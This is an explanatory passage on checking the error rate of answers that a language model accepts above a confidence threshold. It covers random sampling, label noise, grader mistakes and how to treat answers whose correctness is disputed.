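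Alves and Vermeersch recommend always reviewing some high-confidence answers, to detect changes and to supply data for retraining. Small changes take a long time to find this way. In a simulation by Priye and colleagues, monitoring with 2,000 checks detected a change of 2.5% in the right answers only 11.3% of the time.

The team has to sample the accepted answers at random. If experts choose which ones to mark, or mark only those that users complain about, the measured error rate could be far from the true one. The team can include extra high-confidence answers as long as it records each answer's chance of being chosen and weights the results accordingly.

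Marking errors can make the threshold stricter. Salem and colleagues randomly reversed some of the labels used to set it. With 5% reversed, Qwen's coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and with 10% reversed it fell to 8.5%. The error rate among accepted answers also fell. Most answers were right, so most of the reversals marked right answers as wrong. With 10% of labels reversed, even a set of entirely correct answers would appear to have a 10% error rate.

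Automatic marking often counts acceptable answers as errors. In one comparison by Kamath and colleagues, 62% of a sample of confident answers marked wrong were valid alternatives or differed only slightly from the answer key.

The opposite mistake, accepting a wrong answer, is more dangerous. An expert may make it because the answer is well written, especially if the expert knows that the model was confident. If experts miss half of all errors, a sample that suggests an error rate below 10% shows only that the true rate is below 20%. Hiding the model's confidence from the experts should reduce the risk of missed errors.

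Experts sometimes can't decide whether an answer is right. Leaving such answers out would bias the sample, because they are more likely to come from hard questions. It is safer to calculate the error rate twice, counting every unsettled answer first as right and then as wrong. If the threshold meets the target both times, the dispute doesn't matter. A sample of 61 accepted answers with no clear mistakes and two unsettled ones still meets the 10% target, because 61 answers allow for two errors. A sample of 29 with one unsettled answer misses the target if that answer is counted as wrong, so the team would have to mark more answers or settle the dispute.

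Terven and colleagues used a more detailed version of this check. A human reviewer graded 150 responses, working from labels proposed by ChatGPT, and could not decide whether three of them were right. The researchers repeated their analysis for all eight ways of marking those three right or wrong. In every case, their trained selector still scored slightly worse on NQ-Open than declining every question.

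If more than 10% of accepted answers remain unsettled, the team can't certify a 10% error rate with this cautious method. Lowering the threshold or collecting more labels of the same kind won't help. The team would need a better way to establish the right answer, such as a second expert, a calculation or a formal proof. Ordinary review of these questions wouldn't be enough either, because a reviewer who can't settle an answer in the sample probably couldn't catch the same error once the model is in use.
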